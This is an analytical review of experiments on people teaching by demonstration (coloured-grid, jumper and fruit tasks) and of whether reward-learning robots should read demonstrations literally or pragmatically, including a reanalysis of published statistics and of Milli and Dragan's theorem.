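The comparison between Do and Show is less precise than the large number of observers suggests, because it relies on only 29 people who were teaching and 29 who were not. Their individual habits affect the result, and the log odds of a correct answer varied between demonstrators with a standard deviation of 0.33. Even with unlimited observers per path, this variation would leave a standard error of about 0.09, compared with the actual 0.11, so a much more precise estimate would require more demonstrators.

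We can also use the same figure to estimate how much the groups overlap. Suppose we picked one Show demonstrator and one Do demonstrator at random and compared how much observers learned from many rounds by each. If demonstrators' abilities follow a bell curve, observers would learn more from the Show demonstrator about four times in five.

Which colours were safe affected observers' accuracy more than whether the demonstrator was teaching. The log odds of a correct answer varied between reward functions with a standard deviation of 0.92. If observers were right 75 per cent of the time for an average reward function, they would be right 88 per cent of the time for one a standard deviation easier and 54 per cent of the time for one a standard deviation harder.

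A likely reason is that people assume an unvisited colour is dangerous. When all three colours are dangerous, an observer who assumes this will judge all three correctly if the player avoids them, whether or not the player is teaching. But if all three are safe and the player takes a short route that crosses only cyan, the same observer will get the other two wrong. If this explanation is right, Show paths should help most when several colours are safe and a teacher can therefore visit more of them. Researchers could check this with the public data.

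### The instruction and confidence

Show paths raised confidence by 3.3 points out of 100, and the instruction raised it by 3.6. But the instruction's effect on the log odds of a correct answer was only a third as large as the effect of show paths.

The sizes of the changes do not suggest that the instruction made people overconfident. If people use 0 on the confidence scale to mean a guess, which is right half the time, and 100 to mean certainty, a rise of 3.6 points corresponds to an expected gain in accuracy of 1.8 percentage points. That is slightly less than the estimated gain of about 2.4. For Show paths, confidence rose by the equivalent of 1.7 percentage points and accuracy by about seven. On this reading, observers underestimated how much a good demonstration had taught them, though people may not use a confidence scale so neatly.

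The form of the question may also explain why the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. In the lawn example, the pragmatic observer was surer than the literal one that the grass was forbidden, but both would answer "forbidden" if asked to choose between "allowed" and "forbidden". Pragmatic reasoning changes the answer to a two-way question only if it moves the observer's belief across 50%. Much of its effect would therefore appear only in the confidence ratings.

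The instruction had a small and uncertain effect on accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from almost exactly 1 to about 1.3, so if accuracy started at 75 per cent, the gain could be almost nothing or as much as four to five percentage points.

A better test of the theory is whether the instruction helped more with Show paths than with Do paths. Pragmatic reasoning should help an observer watching a teacher but can mislead one watching a doer. An observer who only pays closer attention after reading that there is something to learn could do better with both. The estimated difference was in the direction the theory predicts, but it was not significant (β = 0.09, standard error 0.14, p = .52).

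That result does not rule out an important difference. Estimating how an effect varies between two groups takes far more data than estimating its average, and this experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.39 or larger, three times the average effect of the instruction. The data are equally compatible with the instruction helping only people who watched teachers and with it helping both groups by the same amount.

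### Strong or weak jumpers

For the jumper task, Ho and colleagues recruited 320 observers, again two for each demonstrator under each instruction. Each observer watched one demonstrator play all 16 rounds and could replay each round's video as often as they liked. After each round, they said whether the jumpers were strong or weak and rated their confidence. They won or lost five cents per answer.

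Show demonstrations had a larger effect here than on the coloured grid (β = 0.90, standard error 0.18, p < .0001). The paper says they increased correctness by 2.31 times, but e^0.90 is 2.46, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The coefficient is consistent with the standard error and test statistic printed beside it, so 2.31 is probably the mistake. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, since an observer who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time would be right 87 per cent of the time using 2.31 and 88 per cent using 2.46.

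The instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy (β = −0.01, standard error 0.10, p = .90), and there was again no sign that it worked differently for Do and Show demonstrations. The table converts the results of both experiments into accuracies, using the same starting accuracy of 75 per cent so they can be compared.

| Change | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Accuracy, up or down from 75% | 95% interval |
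|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid: Show path instead of Do | 1.49 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 82% | 78 to 85% |
| Coloured grid: observer receives the instruction | 1.14 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 77% | 75 to 79% |
| Jumpers: Show rounds instead of Do | 2.46 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 88% | 84 to 91% |
| Jumpers: observer receives the instruction | 0.99 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 75% | 71 to 78% |

The interval for the Show rounds in the jumper task may be too narrow. Four observers watched the same 16 rounds from each demonstrator, so they probably made similar mistakes. The coloured-grid analysis allowed for differences between demonstrators, but the jumper analysis apparently did not, since Ho and colleagues list separate baselines only for grids, participants and round numbers. At worst, if the four observers of each demonstrator differed only by chance, the true standard error would be about twice the published one. The effect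 would still be significant (p ≈ .01), so the conclusion that Show demonstrations help would hold.

Neither the instruction nor the type of demonstration significantly affected observers' confidence. This is odd because observers were right more often in the Show rounds. Show demonstrators also made more jumps, which should make a well-calibrated observer more confident, but extra jumps also produce more conflicting results. An observer who sees two long jumps and one short one has no more reason to be confident than one who sees a single long jump, and may feel less confident.

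The published comparison also does not show how observers reached their answers. Many could have counted how often the marker moved two squares without thinking about why the player jumped. Rounds in which a player tries to clear a red square with a strong jumper and fails would show which method observers used. After such a failure, an observer who considers the player's choice should still lean towards "strong", while one who looks only at the distance should lean towards "weak". If observers usually answered "strong" in those rounds, demonstrators were right to rely on them to read intentions.

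### Why the instruction seemed to help in only one task

Ho and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the different results. The jumper task had only two possible answers, strong or weak, while the coloured grid had eight possible reward functions, so observers in the jumper task had less to work out through pragmatic reasoning. They also suggest that the difference between Do and Show demonstrations was so large that the instruction could have little effect.

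Neither reason is fully convincing. Observers of the coloured grid also chose between two answers each time, safe or dangerous, although the colours can inform each other, as when a detour to orange and cyan that avoids purple gives a hint about purple. The lack of room to improve could explain why the instruction did not help people who watched Show rounds, if they were already nearly always right, but it does not explain the result for people who watched Do rounds, who made more mistakes.

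A more basic problem is that the instruction may have had the same small effect in both tasks, or no effect in either. The interval for its odds ratio in the jumper task runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, which includes the 1.14 from the coloured grid. The two coefficients differ by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.12, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

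If the difference is real, the kind of evidence observers see in the jumper task could explain it. The distance the marker moves gives them information about the jumpers whatever the player intended. On the coloured grid, the points are hidden and observers can learn only from the player's choices, so how they interpret those choices should matter more.

The number of rounds may matter too. Observers of the coloured grid saw one path from a stranger, whereas observers in the jumper task who received no instruction had 16 rounds to notice that their partner kept making unnecessary jumps. If they worked out that they were being taught, the instruction would have given them no new information. An effect of instruction that appeared in the early rounds and then faded would support this explanation.

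Even on the coloured grid, the instruction may have been redundant for some people. The researchers told everyone that they would see a demonstration from a partner, which already suggests some cooperation. The paths may also have revealed that the demonstrators were teaching, since some stepped back and forth between orange and cyan, and people tended to see such repetitive, seemingly aimless movement as communicative in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*. The instruction was misleading for other observers, because it was false for everyone who watched a Do path, and Milli and Dragan's analysis suggested that some Show demonstrators hardly taught either.

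In the existing experiments, one group of observers was told that the partner was teaching, while the other was told nothing about the partner and could have made their own assumptions. Telling the second group that the partner was only playing for points and did not know anyone was watching would give a stronger contrast. Both groups would then have something to read about the partner, which would make a difference in attention less likely.

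Studies of children have found larger effects of this kind. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012) in which an adult tidying a table put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. One group of children first heard the adult say "Look, watch this". A second group saw the adult place the block deliberately but silently, and a third saw the adult apparently drop it by accident. All the children then played with blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard the invitation explored the blocks for longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips, while the other two groups did not differ detectably. An adult speaking directly to a child is a much stronger signal than a sentence on a screen, and the researchers had deliberately made the demonstration's purpose ambiguous.

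Another of their examples shows how an average can hide such an effect. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) had infants watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult had first called the infant by name, more infants copied the head movement if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. When she had not engaged the infant, whether her hands were free made no detectable difference. Engaging the infants had no significant effect on average, because it changed what they learned from the two versions of the movement in opposite directions. On the coloured grid, the instruction could similarly have helped with some paths and hurt with others. Analysing each colour separately could test this, because pragmatic reasoning should improve judgments of dangerous colours that the demonstrator avoided and worsen judgments of safe colours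 that the demonstrator happened to miss.

### Naming the safe colours and using them

Demonstrators in the Show condition on the coloured grid expected their partner to play on a new grid and earn points there. The observers instead answered three questions about colours, and observers in the jumper experiment answered one question about jumpers, so neither experiment measured how well people act on what they have learned.

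More accurate answers do not always lead to more points. On a grid with a clear white route to the goal, an observer could avoid every coloured square and collect all ten points without learning anything. Knowing which colours are safe matters more when every route crosses coloured squares. Suppose one route crosses three orange squares and the other three purple ones, and only orange is safe. An observer who chooses the wrong route loses six points. If observers judge each colour correctly 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and pick a route at random when they think both colours are safe or both are unsafe, they will choose wrongly a quarter of the time. They will then lose 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.1 points at 82 per cent accuracy.

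The experiment also counted the two kinds of mistake equally, as one wrong answer each, although they affect points differently in play. An observer who thinks a dangerous colour is safe may lose two points on each square of that colour, while one who thinks a safe colour is dangerous may only walk further, without losing points. If Show paths mainly correct the belief that unvisited safe colours are dangerous, they could raise accuracy a lot but points very little.

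A simple way to fix both problems is to let observers play after they watch. Some of the new grids would need to have no white route, so that observers' beliefs about the colours affected their score.

Observers also saw every path to its end, so the experiment did not measure how quickly they learned. Ho and colleagues note that it did not directly test their models' predictions about how beliefs develop during a path. Show paths could teach more because each step is better chosen, or partly because they contain more steps. Stopping the animation after the same number of moves in both conditions and asking for judgments then would separate these explanations. The answer matters for learners who have to act before a demonstration ends or who have time for only a short one.

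## Choosing how a reward-learning algorithm should read the demonstrations

Algorithms can also learn more from Show paths than from Do paths, even if they aren't designed to expect teaching. Ho and colleagues found this in 2016 with *maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard method that assumes every demonstrator is just doing the task. A pragmatic algorithm, which expects teaching, could in theory learn still more. But it can go wrong when people are not teaching, and it has not yet outperformed a literal algorithm on real demonstrations.

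### What a literal algorithm gains from teaching

The maximum-likelihood method starts with a guess at how many points each colour is worth. It calculates how likely a softmax player with those values is to make the recorded moves, adjusts the values slightly to make the moves more likely, and repeats until no small adjustment helps. It produces a single estimate for each colour, which need not be 0 or −2.

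Ho and colleagues ran the method on people's paths from the coloured grid and on the most probable paths from their models of doing and teaching. In both cases, the estimates were closer to the true values with Show paths than with Do paths. They published the average distances only in a chart and reported no significance test, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

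The algorithm also benefited from a rule that only the goal square could have a positive value. Without that limit, teaching could have misled it badly. Suppose a teacher chooses nine times out of ten to step on a safe orange square instead of an equally convenient white one. With λ = 1, the value of orange that best explains those choices is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, because a doer would favour orange that strongly only if it earned points. A robot that acted on this estimate might never go to the goal, since five steps on orange would appear to earn more than the ten points there. With the limit, the best estimate is zero, which is correct. But designers would have no reason to impose the limit unless they already knew that colours cannot earn points.

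How much a literal robot learns from a teacher also depends on how much randomness its model of a doer includes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this in their simulations of instructive demonstrations. Their program calculated how close a player with the true reward function would stay, on average, to each of several landmarks on the grid, then looked for a single path that came near those averages while still earning reward. The robot did best with a moderate amount of randomness in its model. It learned nothing from the demonstration with a model of entirely random moves, and with a model of perfect play it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

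In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues tested three simulated observers on human paths: a literal one, a pragmatic one, and one that was undecided about whether the demonstrator was trying to inform. All three ended closer to the truth after Show paths than after Do paths. In the jumper task, the final belief in the correct jumper type was 8 percentage points higher for the literal observer, 11 for the pragmatic one and 9 for the undecided one (p < .001 for each). On the coloured grid, the undecided observer's belief in the truth was 23 points higher. A designer has to know which observer learns most from a given path, and these figures don't measure that because they compare Show and Do paths for the same observer.

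### The case for expecting to be taught

In an assistance game, a person has a reason to teach the robot, so it seems natural for the robot to expect teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues argued that a robot should interpret a person's actions by assuming the person knows the robot is learning from them.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example, teaching earns extra points even if the robot takes the demonstration literally rather than as teaching. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each item whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55 points and a staple is worth the rest of the point. A literal robot that sees one of each concludes that the two are worth exactly the same, while a pragmatic one concludes only that their values are close. The pragmatic robot's beliefs are more accurate, but both robots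 respond to each of the person's choices in the same way, so the extra points come entirely from the person's decision to teach.

The literal reading does more harm in Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, where the robot can be too confident in the wrong shape for the person to correct it. The person and the robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One of the two possible shapes needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. When a person who wants the first shape puts their block at the side, the literal robot still puts its own on top if it initially gave that shape a probability of less than one-third.

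A pragmatic robot treats a side block placed first as a request for the two-sided shape, however unlikely that shape seemed beforehand. It assumes that a person who wanted the other shape would have started with the top block, because a side block is easier to misread. That person could place either block first without losing anything. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy when every goal has its own signal and sending a signal loses the person nothing. Their algorithm finds this strategy about as quickly as it could solve the game if the robot already knew the goal.

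They also respond to Milli and Dragan's doubts about pragmatic robots. They argue that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to what a person does, and so gives that person more control over the result, even if its model of people is inaccurate.

Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, and their proof assumes a person who responds to any advantage, however small. Suppose the person imagines a literal robot that starts with a 10 per cent belief in the two-sided shape and chooses its moves with a softmax temperature of 1. If the person wants the other shape, starting with the top block gains them about 0.2 points out of a possible 2, because the robot is less likely to make a mistake afterwards. At a temperature of 0.2, the advantage shrinks to about 0.003 points. Few people would notice an advantage that small, so designers might have to tell users what each first move means.

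### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan compared the two ways a robot can be wrong about a person: treating a teacher as a doer, and treating a doer as a teacher. They considered any game in which the person and the robot share the same score. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a doer, and the pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The teacher need not be perfect, but must do at least as well with the literal robot as a doer would. If U is a pair's average score, then

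$$U(\text{teacher, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{doer, literal}) \ge U(\text{doer, pragmatic})$$

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

- No robot does better with a teacher than the pragmatic robot, so the literal robot cannot.
- By definition, a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a doer does.
- No robot does better with a doer than the literal robot, so the pragmatic robot cannot.

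It follows that a robot that mistakes a doer for a teacher never scores higher than one that mistakes a teacher for a doer.

The example of grass and pavement can put numbers on this. The score is the natural logarithm of the robot's final belief in the true rule, averaged over the possible rules and routes. A robot that is always certain and right scores 0, and one that sees nothing scores −0.69. When a pragmatic robot watches a doer, a quarter of the cases are walks on the pavement although grass is allowed, which leave the robot with a belief of only 1/5 in the truth. Half are walks on the pavement because grass is forbidden, which leave it with a belief of 4/5. In the remaining quarter, the doer walks on the grass and the robot becomes certain of the truth. The average is

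$$\tfrac14 \ln \tfrac15 + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac45 \approx -0.51$$

The table gives the other scores, including those of an undecided robot that starts with even odds on whether the person is teaching.

| Robot | Watching a teacher | Watching a doer |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Literal | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Undecided | −0.32 | −0.48 |

The scores match Milli and Dragan's ranking, which does not cover the undecided robot. That robot scores within 0.01 of the better of the other two, no matter who it watches.

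However, the theorem compares pairs that contain different people, and a designer can choose only the robot. A literal robot watching a teacher scores 0.17 more than a pragmatic robot watching a doer, but 0.14 of that comes from having a teacher to watch. The pragmatic robot scores 0.027 more than the literal one when both watch a teacher and 0.037 less when both watch a doer, so the designer should choose the pragmatic robot if more than about 57 per cent of people teach.

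That threshold can be much higher or lower in other tasks. In the block game, the literal robot always builds the more common shape if fewer than a third of users want the two-sided one. The pragmatic robot always builds the right shape for a teacher, but it builds the wrong one for half of the doers who want the more common shape, because they happen to start with a side block. The table shows how often each robot succeeds, assuming its initial beliefs match what users want.

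| Users who want the two-sided shape | Literal robot, any user | Pragmatic robot, teacher | Pragmatic robot, doer | Teachers needed to favour the pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 65% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 55% | 78% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in both rows, but the pragmatic robot risks losing 5 percentage points to gain 30 in the top row, and risks losing 35 to gain 10 in the bottom row. A designer therefore can't choose a robot from the theorem alone, and also needs to estimate how many users teach and how much the pragmatic robot could gain or lose.

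*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises the theorem as showing that a pragmatic learner with a literal human always does worse than the reverse, although the proof allows ties. The survey also describes a result by Skalse and Abate that bears on the design of a literal robot. Inference based on softmax choice can tolerate quite a range of errors in the model of the person, while inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates none.

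### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then ran both robots on the 2016 coloured-grid paths, with the model settings from the 2018 paper. After each path, each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. It had to be right about all three colours, so a random guess would succeed one time in eight.

From most to least accurate, the combinations were the literal robot on Show paths, the pragmatic robot on Show paths, the literal robot on Do paths and the pragmatic robot on Do paths. The literal robot on Show paths was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic robot on Do paths, which is consistent with the theorem. The pragmatic robot should have done best with people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse than the literal one. That difference was not significant, and Milli and Dragan give the accuracies only in a chart. Still, the data gave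 no reason to choose the pragmatic robot for either group.

The pragmatic robot did beat the literal one with simulated teachers, so the human teachers must have differed from the model. One difference is that only 70 per cent of them fitted the teaching model better than the doing model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture of teachers and doers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. For the average to fall that far, the pragmatic robot must have been right only about two-thirds of the time with the simulated doers.

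In another simulation, people switched between teaching and doing from one move to the next. If everyone followed the teaching model for half of their moves, the pragmatic robot was still 97 per cent accurate. If the proportion varied between people as much as it did among the real participants, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. Differences in how often people taught therefore reduced accuracy more than having everyone teach only half the time.

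However, a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan therefore conclude that people also departed from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways, and that these departures affected the literal robot less.

Simple slips could mislead the algorithm, since a single slip can rule out the true reward function if the model treats slips as almost impossible. The 2021 simulations included a 5 per cent chance of a random move, which would limit this effect. With four possible moves, even the least likely one has a probability of 1.25 per cent, so one move can change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most about 77. Researchers could add the same chance of a random move to Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot and run it on the 2016 paths again.

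Human observers did not have the same difficulty. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to teach helped slightly on the coloured grid and did no clear harm, even to those who watched Do paths. The comparison with the robots is loose, because people judged each colour separately. A plausible explanation is that people treated this information as a hint and ignored it when a path did not look like teaching, while the pragmatic robot applied its model of a teacher to every move.

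### Why a better description of people may not help

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the people it watches, their better-fitting mixture of teaching and doing, but its inferences were no more accurate. They say that estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference either, although the result they plot uses the same mixture for everyone.

This is less strange than it sounds, because predicting a path from a reward function is a different task from inferring the reward function from the path. Bayes' theorem, written with logarithms, shows how the two are related:

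$$\ln P(\text{path} \mid R) = \ln P(R \mid \text{path}) + \ln P(\text{path}) - \ln P(R)$$

If R is the true reward function, the left-hand side measures how well the model predicts the path. The first term on the right measures how strongly an observer using the model will believe the truth. The second measures how probable the model makes the path, averaged over all reward functions, and the third is the observer's prior, which does not depend on the model. A model can therefore predict paths better just by improving the second term, for example by including people's habit of taking routes with a single turn, which may give no information about which colours are safe.

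Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model can predict demonstrations better but infer the reward worse. In the example, a robot considers two reward functions, A and B, equally likely, and people can take a left, middle or right path. In nine demonstrations, people with A take the left path twice and the middle path once, while people with B take the middle path twice and the right path four times. An accurate model matches these frequencies. A distorted model matches them for A, but gives people with B a two-thirds probability of taking the middle path instead of one-third.

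The nine demonstrations are four times as probable under the accurate model as under the distorted one, but only the middle path is ambiguous. For that path, the accurate model gives B a probability of one-half, while the distorted model gives it two-thirds. Two of the three middle paths came from people with B, so the distorted model gives the true answers a higher combined probability, 4/27 (about 0.148) compared with 1/8 (0.125). The paper prints a figure equivalent to 8/81 for the distorted model, which would reverse the result, but its data give 4/27.

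The distorted model does better here because the robot's prior is wrong. The prior gave B a probability of one half, but B accounted for six of the nine demonstrations, and the model's error happens to offset this. The same explanation cannot apply to the coloured grid, where a uniform prior was correct because every participant demonstrated each of the eight reward functions once. If both the prior and the model are right, no other model can give the true reward function a higher score on average. The mixture was therefore presumably still wrong about something that mattered for inference on the coloured grid, and it may have fitted better mainly because it assigned a higher probability to people's slips.

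Researchers could instead choose the settings that make the robot assign the highest probability to the true reward functions. Milli and Dragan suggest this but warn that the calculation is harder, because the score for each demonstration depends on how well every other reward function would explain it. Researchers would also have to test the settings on new demonstrators, since with only 29 people in the Show condition, a flexible model could easily fit their individual quirks.

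### Algorithms that use or encourage teaching

Experiments with simulated teachers have been more favourable to pragmatic learning. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Suppose a red and a green block are close together and the goal is to bring the blue block close to the green one. A doer might move the blue block, which could end up near both the red and the green, while a teacher would move the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

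The researchers produced such teachers by giving the arm an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its goal from its own movements. They rewarded the pragmatic learners in the same way. The table shows how often learners identified the goal of a demonstration.

| Demonstrator and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Doer, literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
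| Doer, pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Teacher, literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Teacher, pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner did twice as well as the literal one even when the demonstrator was a doer. This does not contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here and neither learner is a best response to a particular kind of demonstrator, so their theorem does not apply. The pragmatic learner infers the demonstrator's goal by working out which goal would have led it to move the same way, and the extra reward makes its own movements easier to tell apart. It does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching. The result suggests that a learner can become better at recognising goals without a model of teaching. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues left detecting whether a demonstrator is teaching for future work.

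A robot can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like paying more. In grid simulations, such errors usually did not change the robot's best course of action but occasionally did great harm.

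In one case, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it inferred badly wrong preferences from their choice. Such mistakes could be especially harmful to a pragmatic robot, which draws stronger conclusions from what people choose not to do. If someone never steps on orange because they did not notice a convenient orange square, a pragmatic robot will be too confident that orange is dangerous.

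*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes a robot that estimates both how rational its teacher is and how rational the teacher believes the robot to be. The robot would also express how confident it is, so that the teacher can see what it has understood. The proposed tests use a card game, first with simulated teachers and then with people, and count how many rounds the robot needs to learn a rule and how often teachers wrongly believe it has understood.

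Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment along these lines with human participants and a real robot arm. When the robot asked for demonstrations, it either gave no further information, first acted out what it had learned so far, or explained in words which feature of the task it was uncertain about. The researchers predicted that the explanation would lead to the most useful demonstrations. To measure usefulness, they trained the same standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on each participant's demonstrations, together with a fixed initial set, and scored the behaviour it learned against the true reward function.

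On the coloured grid, the equivalent would be to tell the demonstrator that the robot is unsure about orange. Unlike the Show participants, the demonstrator would not have to guess what the observer believes. The robot would also have better grounds for reading the demonstration pragmatically, since it would know that the person was answering a question. If the pragmatic robot then beat the literal one, that would suggest it did poorly on the 2016 paths at least partly because it could not tell who was teaching or what they were trying to teach.

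## Judging how consistent the effects are across samples and tasks

The results of these experiments appear in four papers published between 2016 and 2021, three by Ho and colleagues and the reanalysis by Milli and Dragan. The papers share much of their data. All four use the paths that 58 people made on the coloured grid in 2016. *Communication in Action* also includes the 2018 study of human observers, and it describes the two earlier papers by Ho and colleagues as preliminary versions of the same work. Without the repeats, there are three samples of demonstrators and two of observers.

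| Sample | Task | Did detours lose points? | Effect of showing | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 demonstrators | Three possible goals | No | Clearer routes | 2016 |
| 58 demonstrators | Coloured grid | Only on dangerous squares | More colours, more coloured squares, more loops | 2016, 2018, 2019, 2021 |
| 80 demonstrators | Jumpers | Yes, for every step and red square | More jumps, more of them risky | 2021 |
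| 1,856 observers | Coloured-grid paths | – | More accurate and more confident | 2018, 2021 |
| 320 observers | Jumper rounds | – | More accurate, no more confident | 2021 |

The researchers recruited all five samples on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the same four people wrote every original study. Only about 100 of the 197 demonstrators were teaching. Ho and colleagues do not mention barring participants in one 2016 experiment from the other, so those two samples may overlap slightly.

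The observers were new participants, but they watched the same demonstrators. If the 29 people who taught on the coloured grid were unusually clear teachers, both the comparison of paths and the observer study would overstate the effect. Milli and Dragan's reanalysis has the same limitation. Outside researchers can catch a mistake in the original analysis, but they cannot tell from the same paths whether the sample was unusual.

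The coloured-grid results also depend on a single arrangement of squares. Every test round used the same grid and starting square, and only the values of the colours changed. It is easy to step back and forth between two safe colours when they share a border near the start, but another layout might make this harder. The jumper task used eight grids, so its results depend less on any one layout.

### Which findings recur

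Teachers' paths differed from doers' paths in the predicted direction in all three demonstrator samples. Human observers learned more from Show paths in both tasks where Ho and colleagues tested them, and so did the simulated observers. The weight on teaching in the fitted model was also higher for Show participants in both tasks.

The agreement is broad, because the three tasks require people to convey different things. But each task had its own measures, so each specific behaviour was measured in only one sample. Ho and colleagues counted clear routes only on the three-goal grid, loops only on the coloured grid and risky jumps only in the jumper task. Their 2016 model predicted loops on the three-goal grid too, but they did not report how often people made them there. The unpredicted swerving towards the third goal was also observed in only one sample.

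Some results differed between tasks. The instruction to observers detectably improved accuracy only on the coloured grid, and Show demonstrations raised confidence only there. The fitted models also gave different results for what teachers expect of their observer. On the coloured grid, Show participants appeared to assume that an observer could learn more from each move than Do participants did (p < .05). In the jumper task, the difference was not significant (p = .33), and the average estimates differed slightly in the opposite direction.

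### A test with fruit

No other group appears to have repeated any of the three experiments with the original materials. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) ran the closest independent test, which they describe in *Guiding Inference* as a conceptual replication of the three-goal experiment. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and had them move around 7-by-15 grids to collect one of three fruits.

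Some participants only had to reach their fruit. Others were told that future participants would watch their path one move at a time and try to guess the fruit as quickly as possible. This instruction fixes a weakness of the original task, in which the partner could wait to see where the path ended. One well-chosen move could reveal the target on the easy grids, but on the difficult grids any two efficient opening moves were consistent with two of the fruits.

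Royka and colleagues used a simulated literal observer to measure how quickly each path revealed its target. The probability the observer assigned to the right fruit rose sooner when people were signalling (p < .001), especially on the easy grids. If the analysis coded the two conditions as 0 and 1, the gap between them was about 14 percentage points after the first move and shrank by about 2 points with each further move. The p-value is probably too small, because the analysis treated each person's eight paths as if they came from eight different people. Even so, the result supports the original finding that people choose less ambiguous routes when someone needs to understand them.

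The signallers, however, used about as many moves as people playing alone (p = .83), even though nobody had asked them to be efficient. Only 36 of the 640 paths in the two conditions were longer than necessary, and most of the extra moves looked like mistakes, such as going too far and turning back.

This makes it unlikely that people loop whenever they teach. An efficient path could convey the whole message in the fruit task, but it often cannot on the coloured grid, because the shortest route misses a safe colour. Royka and colleagues argue that people signal efficiently when they can and become inefficient only when they must, which would explain both results. They did not test whether people become inefficient when they must, because their grids never required a detour.

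Experiments on physical movement also find that people act differently for someone else than they do alone. Royka and colleagues cite several in which people working with a partner reached for one of two targets along a higher or wider path than they would alone. Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues studied a similar question with a motion-tracking camera in *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures* (2018). These studies make it more plausible that people adjust their actions for an observer, but they do not test whether people can plan a series of moves to teach a rule.

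### How well untrained people teach

People who demonstrate a task differently when teaching it do not necessarily teach it well. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, compared human teachers with the best possible teacher and had no group that only did the task. They asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a robot how to cross a map. Participants chose only where each demonstration started, and the program drew the best route from that square, so they could not make detours.

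In one version, crossing dark terrain used ten times as much battery power as crossing light terrain. The best starting point was one from which a short dark route and a long light route used almost the same amount of power. The robot could then learn how strongly the teacher preferred light terrain, whereas it would have learned little if one route had been obviously better.

Five of the 40 people who received no advice chose the best demonstrations, compared with 17 of another 40 who read that a path is more informative when the alternatives are also good options. With the four versions of the task pooled, a difference this large would occur in about 1 in 200 experiments if the advice had no effect (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .005).

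Cakmak and Lopes also measured how many of the possible reward functions still fitted the demonstrations. In the battery task, an ideal demonstration left 0.06 per cent of them. People without advice left 54 per cent on average, and people with advice left 30 per cent. According to the published figures, this was the only version in which advice reduced the share significantly, but the text of the paper gives a different version.

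These results are compatible with those of Ho and colleagues. People can be more informative when they teach than when they just do the task, and still be far from the best possible teachers. Some of the mistakes also suggest that people used simple rules. For example, some people assumed the longest path would teach the most. On the coloured grid, that rule would produce long, wandering paths that happened to be informative.

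Other researchers have since tried to give teachers similar help. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) describes a 24-person experiment with a system that uses a measure of uncertainty to suggest which demonstrations would be informative.

### Teaching a live partner

The results least favourable to the idea that people teach with detours come from a game with live partners. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), learners steered a robot character for eight seconds to collect objects whose value depended on their colour and shape. In the demonstration groups, the teacher then played the same round while the learner watched. The teacher's own score did not count, and both players' bonuses depended on the learner's score, so a teacher could give up any number of points to make something clear.

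Most teachers went for the highest score. Teachers' totals did not differ significantly from those of 56 people who played alone and could see what each object was worth (p = .35). Teachers scored about 0.16 standard deviations lower, based on the published t value, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 lower to about 0.2 higher. When teachers scored below the maximum, Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy, such as collecting a single object to show its value.

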